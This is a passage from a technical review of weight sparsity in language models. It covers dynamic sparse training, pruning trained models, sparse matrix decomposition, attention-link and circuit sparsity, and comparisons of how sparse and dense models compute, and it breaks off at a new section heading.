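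They also tested another way of choosing the mask, which Louizos and colleagues proposed in 2018. It replaces the count of nonzero weights with a smooth approximation, so that gradient descent can reduce the count directly. A strong penalty often switched off all the weights and stopped the models from learning, so they kept the penalty from pushing the count below a set minimum. Even then, on a toy language task, the loss was slightly higher at every level of sparsity than with their own method, which keeps the largest weights. Keeping the largest weights is therefore a reasonable choice among known methods, but a comparison with one alternative does not show that it is close to the best possible.

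### Letting the connections move

As Evci and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-50 showed, a network with a fixed mask can get stuck in a poor solution. One response is to let the mask change while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant. Researchers call this dynamic sparse training, and it works as follows:

1. Start with a sparse network, usually with its connections in random positions.
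2. Train only those weights for a set number of steps, such as 100.
3. Remove a fraction of them, usually the ones closest to zero.
4. Add the same number of new connections elsewhere.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

SET, a method from 2018, adds the new connections at random. RigL, which Evci and colleagues published in 2020, adds them where the gradient is largest, because a new weight there should reduce the loss fastest. Gao and colleagues describe RigL as similar to their own method, with a slightly different rule for removing weights. However, they start with dense models and choose the mask again at every step.

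*Do We Actually Need Dense Over-Parameterization?* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2021) argues that a network does not need to be dense at any one time if it tries enough different connections during training. *BARTER* (Sui, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) summarises the idea as a link between how well a sparse network trains and how many arrangements of connections it explores.

This becomes much harder at extreme sparsity. Suppose that 10 per cent of the weights are nonzero and that the program replaces a fifth of them at random every 100 steps. After 20,000 steps, about 99 per cent of all positions will have held a nonzero weight. At a density of one in 1,000, only about 4 per cent would have done so under the same schedule. A sparser network therefore needs far more replacements, or a better way to guess which connections will be useful.

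### A fault in the optimiser

Dynamic sparse training worked well for image classifiers before researchers tried it much on language models. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, found that when standard versions were used on language models, the loss jumped after every change of mask and took some time to recover. The jumps were bigger in larger models. Removing weights without adding new ones caused no jump, so the new connections were responsible.

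The cause was Adam, which sets the size of each update to roughly

learning rate × |m| / √v,

where m is a running average of the weight's gradient and v a running average of its square. For a weight with a long history, the gradients partly cancel in m, so the update is usually smaller than the learning rate. A new weight has no history, and both averages start at zero. With the usual settings, after one gradient g they are 0.1g and 0.001g², so the first update is 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2, times the learning rate. Adam includes a correction for this at the start of training, but the correction depends on the total number of steps so far and has worn off by the time the new weight appears.

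The SMET method restarts the step count for each new weight and raises that weight's learning rate from zero over ten steps. It also multiplies the overall learning rate by 1/√d, where d is the density. Gao and colleagues' factor of 1/√L0 depends on density in the same way.

Xiao and colleagues compared the methods on a language model with 350 million weight positions, trained on 2.6 billion tokens of web text. The table gives each model's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

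| Training method | 50% nonzero | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mask | 22.90 | 23.55 | 25.40 | 27.44 |
| SET | 24.71 | 26.38 | 27.87 | 28.96 |
| RigL | 25.75 | 27.83 | 28.85 | 29.90 |
| SMET | 21.61 | 22.93 | 23.93 | 25.85 |

A SMET model that keeps 10 per cent of its weights does about as well as a RigL model that keeps 50 per cent. Switching from RigL to SMET at 10 per cent density lowers the loss by about 0.15 nats, while cutting the density from 50 to 10 per cent with SMET raises it by about 0.18 nats. A flaw in training can therefore raise the loss nearly as much as removing four-fifths of the nonzero weights. The result held on a second model, with 600 million positions and different text, where SMET reached a perplexity of 21.80 with 12.5 per cent of the weights, against 22.83 for SET with 50 per cent.

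The same results give only weak support to the idea that exploring many masks makes up for density. SET and RigL both did worse than a fixed mask. When the researchers corrected the updates to new weights but kept the ordinary learning rate, the changing mask was still slightly worse than the fixed one at three of the four densities. SMET beat the fixed mask at every density only after they also raised the learning rate, so much of its advantage may come from the learning rate rather than from trying more connections.

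At 10 per cent density, the penalty relative to dense training was small for a model with a billion weight positions and larger for one with 130 million. Xiao and colleagues conclude that sparsity harms larger models less. But both models were trained on 5.2 billion tokens, which is about 40 tokens per position for the smaller model and only five for the larger one. A dense model with so little training may not yet make good use of all its weights, so longer training could widen the gap between dense and sparse models. Xiao and colleagues also kept the embedding and output layers dense, whereas Gao and colleagues made those sparse too.

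Their fix would probably not help Gao and colleagues much, because Gao's team keeps Adam's running averages even for weights that are set to zero. Those averages are already in place when a weight becomes nonzero again. Even if they weren't, the team's Adam settings would make the first update about 0.45 times the learning rate, instead of 3.2 times. Something else is probably holding back the sparsest models.

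### The same density, very different penalties

Tyagi, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The smaller model, trained with RigL, had a perplexity of 22.34 with 40 per cent of its weights at zero, almost the same as the dense model's 22.21. Its perplexity rose to 29.87 at 80 per cent sparsity and 53.76 at 90 per cent. The penalties relative to the dense model are about 0.01, 0.30 and 0.88 nats.

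The jump at 90 per cent is much smaller in other experiments, so the penalty at a given density is not a fixed property of language models. In the larger GPT-2, going from 50 to 90 per cent sparsity with RigL raised the loss by 0.87 nats. In Xiao and colleagues' model, which is about the same size, the same change with the same method raised it by only 0.15. The two studies used different text and training settings, and it is unclear which of these differences matters most.

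Sparse image networks can even be more accurate than dense ones. Tyagi and colleagues trained an MLP-Mixer, a classifier built mainly from large weight matrices, on ImageNet. With 90 per cent of its weights at zero, it reached 73.0 per cent accuracy using RigL, against 72.4 per cent for the dense version.

They also developed a method that allows nonzero weights only along diagonals of each matrix. On GPT-2 with 90 per cent zeros, it did slightly worse than RigL, as one might expect from a stricter rule. But it did better than RigL on two image networks at the most extreme sparsities, up to 99.99 per cent. RigL can put weights anywhere, including along diagonals, so it could have reached those better networks too. Its lower accuracy there must come at least partly from poor training, not from a lack of good sparse networks.

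Similarly, a wide network can copy a narrower one with the same number of nonzero weights by leaving its extra neurons unused. Wu and colleagues and Frantar and colleagues sometimes saw loss rise slightly at very high sparsity. A lack of expressive power cannot explain this rise, because weights that gave at least as low a loss existed and training did not find them. Overfitting is also an unlikely cause in Wu and colleagues' runs, which used each piece of text only once.

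### Connections that lead nowhere

When very few weights are left, some of them can stop doing anything useful. A neuron's incoming connections are wasted if it has no outgoing ones, and a neuron with no incoming connections can pass on only a constant. *When Sparsity Breaks Connectivity* (Pasande, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) studied how often this happens in small image classifiers with four layers of weights.

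In a layer with 1,024 inputs and 512 neurons, where one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the average neuron has about one input connection. If the connections are placed at random, about 36 per cent of neurons have none. These losses multiply across layers. If half the neurons before a connection receive any signal and half of those after it can reach the output, only about a quarter of the connections lie on a complete path from input to output.

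With 99.9 per cent of the weights at zero and random regrowth, 48 per cent of the connections lay on a complete path at the end of training. When every layer had the same density, only 19 per cent did. The researchers then had the program remove dead-end connections first and add most new ones where they would complete a path. This raised the 48 per cent to more than 98 per cent.

The new rules recovered part of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy with random regrowth fell from 24.8 per cent at 99 per cent sparsity to 8.2 per cent at 99.9 per cent. With the new rules it fell only to 14.7 per cent, so broken paths account for about 40 per cent of the drop. The rest of the drop remained even though nearly every connection was now on an unbroken path. It could reflect a real shortage of weights or other problems with training.

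Pasande and colleagues also trained an MLP-Mixer on CIFAR-100 with one weight in 1,000 nonzero, the same density as in the sparsest language models. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top three guesses:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dense | 66.3% |
| Sparse, new connections at random | 45.8% |
| Sparse, new connections that complete paths | 57.5% |
| Sparse, new connections where the gradient is largest | 61.1% |

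Choosing connections by gradient instead of at random removed about three-quarters of the measured penalty. That fraction is probably an overestimate, because a version with 99 per cent zeros reached 71.9 per cent, which suggests that the dense network was overfitting. The result is still the clearest evidence that poor training can cause much of the penalty at this density, although it comes from a small image task.

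Transformers are less vulnerable to broken paths, because the residual stream carries information past a layer even if its connections fail. Single neurons can still lose all their inputs or outputs, which is a possible cause of the dead neurons that Gao and colleagues report. But their method already uses gradients for every position, much like the rule that worked best for the MLP-Mixer. Their results may therefore already include some of the improvement available from choosing connections well.

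### Starting from a trained dense model

If the main difficulty is finding a good sparse network, a trained dense model might be a useful place to start. Frantar and colleagues tested this with image classifiers trained on 16 billion images. They gradually removed weights while training the models for about another 0.9 billion images, 5.6 per cent of the original amount. They then used their scaling law to estimate how much data it would take to train equally good sparse models from random weights.

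For models with 50 or 75 per cent zeros, training from scratch would take 4.0 to 4.9 times as much data as starting from a dense network, or roughly 3.6 to 4.4 billion images. At 87.5 per cent sparsity, the multiple falls to about 2.5 to 2.7. The researchers think the advantage of starting dense shrinks because a sparser network ends up further from the dense one it started as.

This advantage depends on already having the dense model. With that model's original training included, the total is about 17 billion images, and training from scratch to 50 or 75 per cent sparsity needs only a fifth to a quarter as many. Dense training clearly finds something a sparse network can reuse, but these results suggest that a sparse network can reach the same loss without a fully trained dense model. They do not show that it can do so without any dense training, because Frantar and colleagues' "from scratch"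 models also keep all their weights for the first quarter of training.

### The best loss for a given number of weights

None of these experiments measures the lowest loss that a network with a given L0 could reach. Each trained model gives only an upper limit on that loss, which falls whenever someone finds a better training method. The best possible dense network of the same shape would give a lower limit, since a dense network can copy any sparse one, but nobody knows its loss either.

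The scaling laws for sparse models have the same weakness, because both Frantar and colleagues and Wu and colleagues chose training settings to work consistently across many model sizes rather than to give the best result for each. Frantar and colleagues expect that more tuning or better pruning could improve their fitted constants significantly, so their estimate that a nonzero weight in a 75 per cent sparse model is worth 2.16 dense weights could be too low.

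Researchers could measure failed optimisation directly in an artificial task. They could build a sparse network with known weights, use it to generate data, and train a second network with the same shape and L0 to imitate it. A perfect solution would exist by design, so with enough data, any remaining error would come from training. Ordinary text and code have no such reference network, so this test could show how well a training method finds sparse solutions but not how low a sparse language model's loss could go.

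## Whether trained dense models can be made sparse afterwards

If dense weights are only a by-product of ordinary training, researchers should be able to make a trained dense model sparse without raising its loss much. So far, they can remove about two-thirds of the weights with a moderate rise in loss, but removing 99 per cent raises it a great deal. These results probably overstate the rise, because the models had very little training in which to recover. Other relevant experiments cut links between tokens or counted how many neurons a task needs, rather than making weights sparse.

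### Removing individual weights

The most direct test is to set weights in a trained model to zero and train the rest to compensate. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, did this with language models of up to 32 billion parameters. Their method estimates how much the loss would rise if a weight w became zero:

score = ½ v w²

Here v is Adam's running average of the weight's squared gradient, which indicates how sensitive the loss is to that weight. A weight of 0.1 with v = 1 scores 0.005, while a weight of 0.02 with v = 100 scores 0.02, so the program would remove the larger weight first. The program ranks all the model's weights together, so some matrices can end up much sparser than others.

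The program removes weights in 50 rounds over the first half of training, removing most of them in the early rounds. It then trains the remaining weights with a fixed mask. The whole process uses 524 million tokens. The table shows the results for two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on Wikipedia text.

| Weights removed | Perplexity, 7 billion parameters | Rise in loss (nats) | Perplexity, 13 billion parameters | Rise in loss (nats) |
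|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | – | 4.88 | – |
| 70% | 7.52 | 0.32 | 6.64 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 11.60 | 0.75 | 10.04 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 13.48 | 0.90 | 12.72 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 19.67 | 1.28 | 22.07 | 1.51 |

A rise of 0.32 nats in loss cuts the typical probability of the right token by about 27 per cent, and a rise of 1.28 cuts it by 72 per cent. These are large increases, and they did not shrink in a bigger model. The loss of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B rose by 0.27 nats at 70 per cent sparsity and by 1.45 at 99 per cent.

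The last row of the table suggests that much of the damage at 99 per cent sparsity comes from incomplete training. The larger Llama model predicts worse than the smaller one despite having nearly twice as many surviving weights, so a shortage of weights is unlikely to be the reason. One possible cause is the learning rate, which was five times lower for the larger model at this sparsity.

More training also helped a great deal. With 95 per cent of its weights removed, the smaller Llama reached a perplexity of 24.34 after 67 million tokens and 13.48 after 524 million tokens of a cleaner mix of text, a difference of 0.59 nats. Even the longer run used only about 0.075 tokens per weight position. *CAST* found that models first trained on more text per parameter need more retraining after pruning, so the sparse Llama models were probably still far from their best.

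Pruning at this level ruins a model unless the remaining weights are retrained. SparseGPT, a widely used method that prunes a model in a single step, gave a perplexity of 5,619 at 95 per cent sparsity. Retraining the remaining weights on the same 524 million tokens reduced this to 18.75. Removing most of a model's weights without retraining the rest therefore shows very little about how well a sparse model could perform.

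Jang and colleagues also tested the rule that Gao and colleagues use, which keeps the largest weights in each matrix. On a model with 125 million parameters at 90 per cent sparsity, this rule gave a perplexity of 47.62, while the new score gave 43.84. The difference in loss is about 0.08 nats, so a better way of choosing weights might also help models that are sparse from early in training.

### What the surviving weights are worth

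A pruned model looks much better next to a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights. Jang and colleagues removed 90.5 per cent of the weights of OPT-1.3B, which left it with about as many as the dense OPT-125M. The pruned model had a perplexity of 25.23 and the dense one 27.60, so the pruned model's loss was 0.09 nats lower. Qwen2.5-1.5B with 67 per cent of its weights removed also beat the dense Qwen2.5-0.5B, by 0.07 nats.

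In scaling laws for sparse models, too, each nonzero weight contributes more to performance than a weight in a dense model. But the pruned models' advantage is small, and they started as larger networks that took more computation to train. A small dense model trained with the same total computation might perform as well.

When Jang and colleagues rounded each surviving weight in a 90 per cent sparse Qwen model from 16 bits to four, perplexity rose by only 0.18, or about 0.01 nats. At this density, the position of each nonzero weight can carry up to 4.7 bits, so a weight's position may hold as much useful information as its value. That would help to explain why spreading a fixed number of weights over more positions lowers the loss.

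However, a model can lose more ability than its pretraining loss shows. The table compares versions of Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and NQ-Open, a set of factual questions.

| Weights removed | Perplexity | GSM8K | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.93 | 87.6% | 25.9% |
| 70% | 9.00 | 28.1% | 14.4% |
| 90% | 13.49 | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 23.39 | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In one problem, a woman earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and $12 an hour for five hours of overtime. The model with 70 per cent of its weights set to zero calculated the overtime rate correctly but added $12 instead of $60. The model with 95 per cent set to zero only repeated parts of the question.

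Small drops in reliability at each step compound in problems with several steps. If an answer takes ten steps and each succeeds 98.7 per cent of the time, the model gets about 88 per cent of answers right. At 88 per cent per step, it gets about 28 per cent right. A moderate rise in loss could therefore accompany a large drop in accuracy on reasoning problems.

Sparsity may not be the only cause of this collapse. The pruned models had further training on general text, which may have made them worse at mathematics. Jang and colleagues compared them with the original dense model rather than with a dense model that had the same extra training. They suggest that training aimed at reasoning might restore some of the lost ability, but they have not tried it.

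### Splitting each matrix into two sparse ones

Removing weights keeps the network's shape, so the surviving connections have to do the work of the missing ones. Another approach adds units to make up for the missing connections. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

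W ≈ AB

This puts a row of intermediate units between the inputs and the outputs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of a few inputs, using weights from A, and passes the result to a few outputs, using weights from B. Suppose four outputs all depend on the sum of the same four inputs. Connecting every input to every output takes 16 weights, while connecting them through one intermediate unit takes eight.

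The product AB can be completely dense even when A and B are mostly zeros, as in this example. The method therefore tests whether a sparse network with extra units can do the same job as W, not whether the model could do without some of W's weights.

To find A and B, Yan and colleagues limit the total number of nonzero entries and minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over inputs h that the layer receives on real text. The program improves A while B stays fixed, then B while A stays fixed, and discards the smallest entries as it goes. An error in W costs nothing if it affects only combinations of inputs that never occur.

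Yan and colleagues approximated one MLP matrix of GPT-2 Small, W, by the product of two matrices, A and B, with a quarter as many nonzero weights. The product differed from W by 41.5 per cent, measured by the overall size of the entries, but a replacement at this sparsity raised the model's loss by only about 0.008 nats. Fitting A and B to the weights alone reduced the error to 36.6 per cent, but the model then predicted text less well. Much of what the dense matrix does therefore seems to make little difference on ordinary text, as one would expect if training leaves weights in place whether or not the model needs them.

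Replacing one matrix is much easier than replacing all of them. GPT-2 Small has 48 attention and MLP matrices, with a total of 84.9 million weights. If replacing each matrix raised the loss by 0.008 nats and the errors simply added up, the total increase would be about 0.4 nats. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 using 26.77 million nonzero weights, about 68 per cent fewer, and the loss was 3.90 nats. They then trained the nonzero values on 16.4 million tokens without changing their positions, which lowered the loss to 3.44 nats.

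It is unclear how much the conversion raised the loss overall, because Yan and colleagues show the original model's loss on this text as a line on a graph but do not state the figure. The improvement of 0.46 nats shows that much of the initial damage was repairable, although some of that improvement may come from training on this kind of text, which would have helped the dense model too.

### Conversion compared with sparse training

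Yan and colleagues also trained a sparse model of the same shape from scratch, using a version of Gao and colleagues' method. It reached a loss of 3.45 after 2.88 billion tokens, about 140 times as many as the conversion used. The comparison favours the converted model in several ways, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that starting from a dense model is the better route to a sparse one.

The 140-fold saving does not count the text on which OpenAI originally trained GPT-2. The researchers also measured the sparse model only 58 per cent of the way through its planned training, when it was still losing weights and its learning rate was about three-quarters of its peak. Models usually improve noticeably as the learning rate falls towards zero, as the converted model's had by the end of its training.

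The two models also have the same number of nonzero weights only outside the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers at the start and turn the final list into predictions at the end. The converted model kept GPT-2's dense embeddings, while about two-thirds of the other model's embedding weights were zero. With embeddings included, the converted model has about 66 million nonzero weights and the other about 39 million, so their nearly equal losses do not show that the two methods produce equally good sparse models.

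The conversion seems to make circuits smaller. Yan and colleagues searched a single converted matrix for the circuit GPT-2 uses to continue a range of years with a later year. When the matrix had a quarter of the original number of nonzero weights, the circuit had 12,303 connections. A transcoder, a common tool that imitates part of a model using features that are rarely active, needed 184,320. The converted matrix was slightly less accurate than the transcoder, so the comparison is a little unequal.

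The researchers also rewrote the matrix in exactly equivalent forms, using random rotations and a standard factorisation into dense parts. These forms needed more connections for the same tasks, so the zeros matter, not just the rewriting.

Even if the conversion took very little compute, it would not show whether the sparsest models could match dense ones. A model that keeps 32 per cent of its weights is more than 300 times as dense as one that keeps one in 1,000, and nobody has yet used this method to convert a whole language model to anything near one in 1,000.

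### Cutting the links between tokens

Attention can become far sparser than this, but the sparsity is in the links between tokens. In each attention head, every token can draw information from itself and every earlier token, so a text of 64 tokens has 2,080 possible links per head. Ordinary attention gives every link at least a tiny strength. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained two language models to use as few links as possible.

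The method puts a gate on each attention link, which is either open or closed. The probability that the gate is open depends on the same query and key that set the strength of attention. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss below a chosen limit. The penalty on open gates increases when the loss is under the limit and decreases when it is over.

GPT-2 ended up with 0.22 per cent of its links, or about five per head in a text of 64 tokens. OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, kept 0.44 per cent. Draye and colleagues describe this as retaining the original loss, but they allowed a small increase. The limit was 3.50 nats for GPT-2, which started at 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, which started at 2.25. (The GPT-2 figures come from different text and a shorter context than those of Yan and colleagues, so they do not supply the missing dense loss.)

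Removing more than 99 per cent of the links raised the loss by only 0.02 to 0.04 nats, which shows that a trained model can be much denser than it needs to be. Circuits for particular tasks also became simpler, with up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges between components.

The weights stayed dense throughout this experiment. The model computes which links to open for each text, and every open link passes information through dense matrices. In GPT-2 Small, the two matrices that carry information through one head have 98,304 weights in total, and a single open link can use them all. The experiment is closer to activation sparsity, which also takes much less compute than weight sparsity.

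### A measurement that suggests dense computation

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse or Dense?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They measured how much of a model's computation they could remove before its predictions changed, without any retraining. They treat the processing of a text as a graph. Each node is the residual stream at one token and one layer. Each edge is something that adds to the stream: one link made by one attention head, the output of one MLP, or the stream carried over from the step before. For each text, they proceed as follows:

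1. Measure the size of each edge by adding up the absolute values of the numbers it carries.
2. Start from the final prediction and work backwards, keeping only edges above a chosen size.
3. Set all the other edges to zero and run the model.
4. Compare the new probabilities for the next token with the original ones. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it is zero if nothing has changed and one if the two sets of probabilities do not overlap.

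They repeat this at 15 sizes and plot the error against the fraction of edges kept. The density of the computation is the area under the curve. If the error fell in a straight line from one to zero, the area would be 0.05 if it reached zero with 10 per cent of the edges, and 0.5 if it reached zero only with all of them.

In 13 models with 0.5 billion to 13 billion parameters, the error fell roughly linearly, and the average density was close to the middle of the range. No small set of edges accounted for nearly all of the computation. In OLMo 2 7B, about 30 per cent of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token, but not the full probability distribution.

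Density also varied with the text, rising when the model had to produce a rare word and, in some models, falling as the context grew longer. Different models tended to need dense computation for the same passages, with an average correlation of 0.48. This suggests that the measure partly reflects how hard a text is to predict.

### Large edges and coarse units

The straight line depends on how Kervadec and colleagues choose which edges to keep. Suppose three edges carry (10, 0), (−10, 0) and (0, 1). The first two cancel out, so the third alone gives the right total. Ranking them by size puts the third edge last, so the method would keep all three. The researchers found that their ranking beats a random one in the model they checked, but they acknowledge that a better ranking could give smaller sets of edges.

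Setting edges to zero can also make a model seem denser than it is. An edge may carry almost the same values on every text, and so hold almost no information about the current one. Later layers still depend on those values, so removing them disrupts the model. Replacing each edge's values with their average, as Gao and colleagues do when they search for circuits, avoids much of this problem.

The units are also coarse. For the last token in a 20-token text, a model with 32 heads per layer has 640 attention links in each layer but only one MLP edge. That edge stands for an entire MLP, which can contain tens of millions of weights. The measure would barely change if most of those weights were zero, as long as the MLP's output stayed the same.

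In practice, the measure therefore mainly covers attention links, which Draye and colleagues also studied. They showed that a 7-billion-parameter model can work with less than 1 per cent of these links if it is retrained. Kervadec and colleagues showed that models use a large share of their edges when they are not retrained. Both results can be true because ordinary training spreads the computation over many more links than necessary.

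### Few neurons, many connections

A dense model looks much sparser at the level of individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for instance, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". They scored each MLP neuron by its estimated contribution to this difference, kept the highest-scoring neurons and fixed the rest at their average activations.

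About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and deleting only those neurons removed nearly all of that preference. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so the circuit uses at most 0.04 per cent of them.

The result depended heavily on the choice of coordinates. When Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in the MLP outputs instead of the neuron activations, they needed about 100 times as many units. The outputs go into the residual stream, whose axes, unlike those of the neurons, are largely arbitrary. The same computation can therefore look sparse or dense depending on where one measures it.

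This is compatible with the straight line that Kervadec and colleagues found, because choosing between two verb forms in simple sentences is much easier than reproducing every probability for any text. Arora and colleagues also tested individual neurons rather than whole MLPs, replaced them with averages rather than zeros, and ranked them by estimated effect rather than size. Each of these choices tends to make circuits smaller.

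A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues searched for the important connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections, an average of about 100 per neuron, to recover more than 80 per cent of the model's preference. Each connection combines the effects of many weights, because one neuron affects another through the thousands of channels in the residual stream.

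The small circuits therefore show that a dense model can use few neurons for a simple task. They don't show whether it could do the task with few weights, or whether a sparse network could do everything else the model does. But in the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, a small circuit also has few weights.

### Writing out a one-layer model in full

Counting connections between meaningful units, instead of raw weights, gives the most detailed evidence on both sides. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* does this for a one-layer transformer from Anthropic with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers describe the model in terms of tokens, positions in the text, possible next tokens and 4,096 features that a transcoder found in the MLP, then calculate each unit's direct effect on the others.

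These effects are called virtual weights. The model stores each input token as 256 numbers and uses another 256 numbers to score each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, these two matrices take about 2.1 million parameters. Multiplying them gives one virtual weight for every pair of tokens, or 16.8 million. Adding the connections that involve features, positions and attention brings the total to about 331 million, or 114 for every original parameter.

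The model's many connections share too few numbers to be set independently, so some end up large without being useful. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token. That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection only makes predictions worse. It is an interference weight, of the kind that the superposition hypothesis predicts.

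To find out how many virtual weights matter, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* ranks them by their estimated effect on the model's predictions. For a connection of strength w to a possible next token, the score is

½ w² × the average of s² p(1 − p),

where s is the activity of the source and p is the probability the model gives to the next token. Suppose the source is a token that makes up one in 1,000 tokens of text. A connection of strength 3 to a next token with a probability of one in a million scores 4.5 × 10⁻⁹. A connection of strength 1 to a next token with a probability of 20 per cent scores 8 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 18,000 times as much. The strength of a connection is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

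The researchers then removed the lowest-scoring connections. The model's loss was 3.38 nats before they removed any.

| Virtual weights kept | Number | Multiple of the original parameters | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 331 million | 114 | – |
| 55% | 182 million | 63 | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 34 | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 17 | 0.070 |
| 1% | 3.3 million | 1.1 | Large |

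People who think dense weights are only a default can point out that 70 per cent of the connections contribute almost nothing. Many of them exist only because the model has to pass everything through 256 channels. A wider network with separate weights for each connection would not need the link from "IN" to "utions" and could leave its weight at zero.

Those who think density is necessary can point to the third column. After the researchers remove 70 per cent of the connections, the model still has 34 times as many connections as parameters. A sparse network that stored each remaining connection as its own nonzero weight would need 99 million of them to match a dense network with 2.9 million. Even with a loss 0.07 nats higher, it would need 50 million. On this view, dense weights are a very compact way to store many useful connections.

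The researchers also measured usefulness directly, by removing individual connections and checking whether the loss rose. In a random sample, 47.6 per cent of connections were helpful on average, though most helped very little. They estimate that 2.4 per cent of all connections provide 90 per cent of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters. Keeping 99 per cent of the benefit would take 13.6 per cent of the connections, or about 45 million.

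These ratios probably overstate how many weights a good sparse network would need, because they allow no intermediate units. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens makes each of another 1,000 more likely. Connecting every pair directly takes a million connections, but only 2,000 are needed if the first group activates a single intermediate unit that makes the second group more likely. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* similarly suggests that units for languages or parts of speech might make the same model much sparser. The original 2.9 million parameters already determine all 331 million connections, so there must be much repetition among the connections.

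The researchers also did not retrain the model after removing connections. Retraining lowered the perplexity of the pruned Llama models from the thousands to below 20, so the poor result with 1 per cent of the virtual weights may be due more to the lack of retraining than to the number of connections the model needs. But the pruned versions also had some help from the dense model, because the researchers added back the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. A sparse network working alone would have to learn that part as well.

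## Whether sparse and dense models compute the same things

When a sparse model reaches the same loss as a dense one, we know that a sparse solution exists, but the dense model may use a different one, just as two programs can sort a list by different methods and give the same output. If the two models work alike, few connections are probably enough for what the dense model does, but if they don't, the dense model's method might still need dense weights. There is fairly good evidence that the two kinds of model behave alike and hold some of the same information, but much weaker evidence that they take the same steps.

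### Which tokens are hard

Two models can have the same average loss and make very different predictions. If one has losses of 0.1 and 3.9 nats on two tokens and the other has 3.9 and 0.1, both average 2 nats. Gao and colleagues therefore compared a sparse model and a dense one token by token. The two models' losses were strongly correlated, about as much as those of two dense models with different random seeds.

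Much of this correlation probably arises because some tokens are harder than others for almost any model to predict. A colon after `else` is easy, for example, while a variable name that a programmer has just invented is hard. Even models that work in very different ways would therefore tend to have high losses on the same tokens. The comparison with the second dense model still shows that making the weights sparse changed the pattern of losses about as little as a new random initialization did. But it covers only the models' outputs, and different computations can produce similar outputs.

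### A weakness that dense models share

The circuit for closing nested lists allowed a more specific test. Its first attention head averages an open-bracket signal over the text so far. Gao and colleagues found that this head's query is close to zero, so every token gets almost the same weight. The second head, which reads the average, has an attention sink, a fixed score that takes a share of the attention but adds nothing to the output. The sink takes nearly all the attention when the average is low, so the head outputs almost nothing, but when the average is high, the attention goes to the text and the head raises the score for two closing brackets.

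Long lists are a problem because the circuit averages the signal over all tokens. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, b open brackets among n tokens give an average of b/n. A flat list with one open bracket in 20 tokens gives 0.05, and a nested list with two gives 0.10, so a threshold of 0.075 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 80 tokens with no new brackets, its average falls to 0.025, below the threshold, and the circuit closes it with one bracket instead of two.

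The intact sparse model's mistakes on long lists closely follow the strength of the channel that stores the average. Gao and colleagues then tested long lists on dense models of similar capability, which failed in the same way, as the sparse model's circuit had predicted.

Gao and colleagues report that the long-list attack works on dense models as well as the sparse one. This suggests that the dense models also rely on some kind of average, but other methods could fail on long lists too. A head that attends to one particular bracket has to single it out from more tokens as the list grows, and very long lists may be rare in the training text. A stray open bracket in an earlier comment would be a better test, because general trouble with length would not cause an error there. Gao and colleagues report that this attack works on the sparse model, but they give no result for dense models.

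### Carrying an edit from one model to the other

Gao and colleagues also studied the internals of the two models by training a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing dense one. The bridges, placed before every attention layer and every MLP, convert the activations of one model into those of the other. Both directions use a linear map, but the conversion from dense to sparse then keeps only the largest values.

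Training adds three goals to the usual one of predicting text. Each bridge should reproduce one model's activations from the other's. The final predictions should also match the dense model's when the dense model runs up to some point in the network and the sparse model takes over, and when the sparse model runs first. A model with four layers has eight places to switch, which allows 2⁸ = 256 mixtures of sparse and dense parts, but the researchers trained only on mixtures with a single switch.

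They then used the bridges to carry edits across. Suppose a channel in the sparse model has activation a on the actual text and a′ on a version with the other kind of quotation mark. The edit adds

s × (a′ − a) × r

to the dense model's activations. Here r is the bridge's row of numbers for that channel, and s sets the strength of the edit, from 0 to 1.

In the first test, the text contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers edited a sparse channel that records the type of mark, as if the string had opened with a single one. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In the second test, the text ended in `return True`, after which the model should start a new line. The researchers edited a channel that records whether a line starts with a word such as `while` or `if`, which would call for a colon. The dense model's probability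 of a colon rose, but less steeply. Gao and colleagues think the effect was weaker because the edit changed only part of what the dense model stores about the line.

The first result is good evidence that the dense model stores the type of quotation mark along a direction that its later layers use, but it does not show that the two models compute the type in the same way. The sparse model was also trained to imitate this particular dense model, so a sparse model trained alone might store different information. Even the mixed runs could succeed without shared steps if the converted activations contain enough information for the second model to complete the task by a different method.

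### When pruning changes the computation

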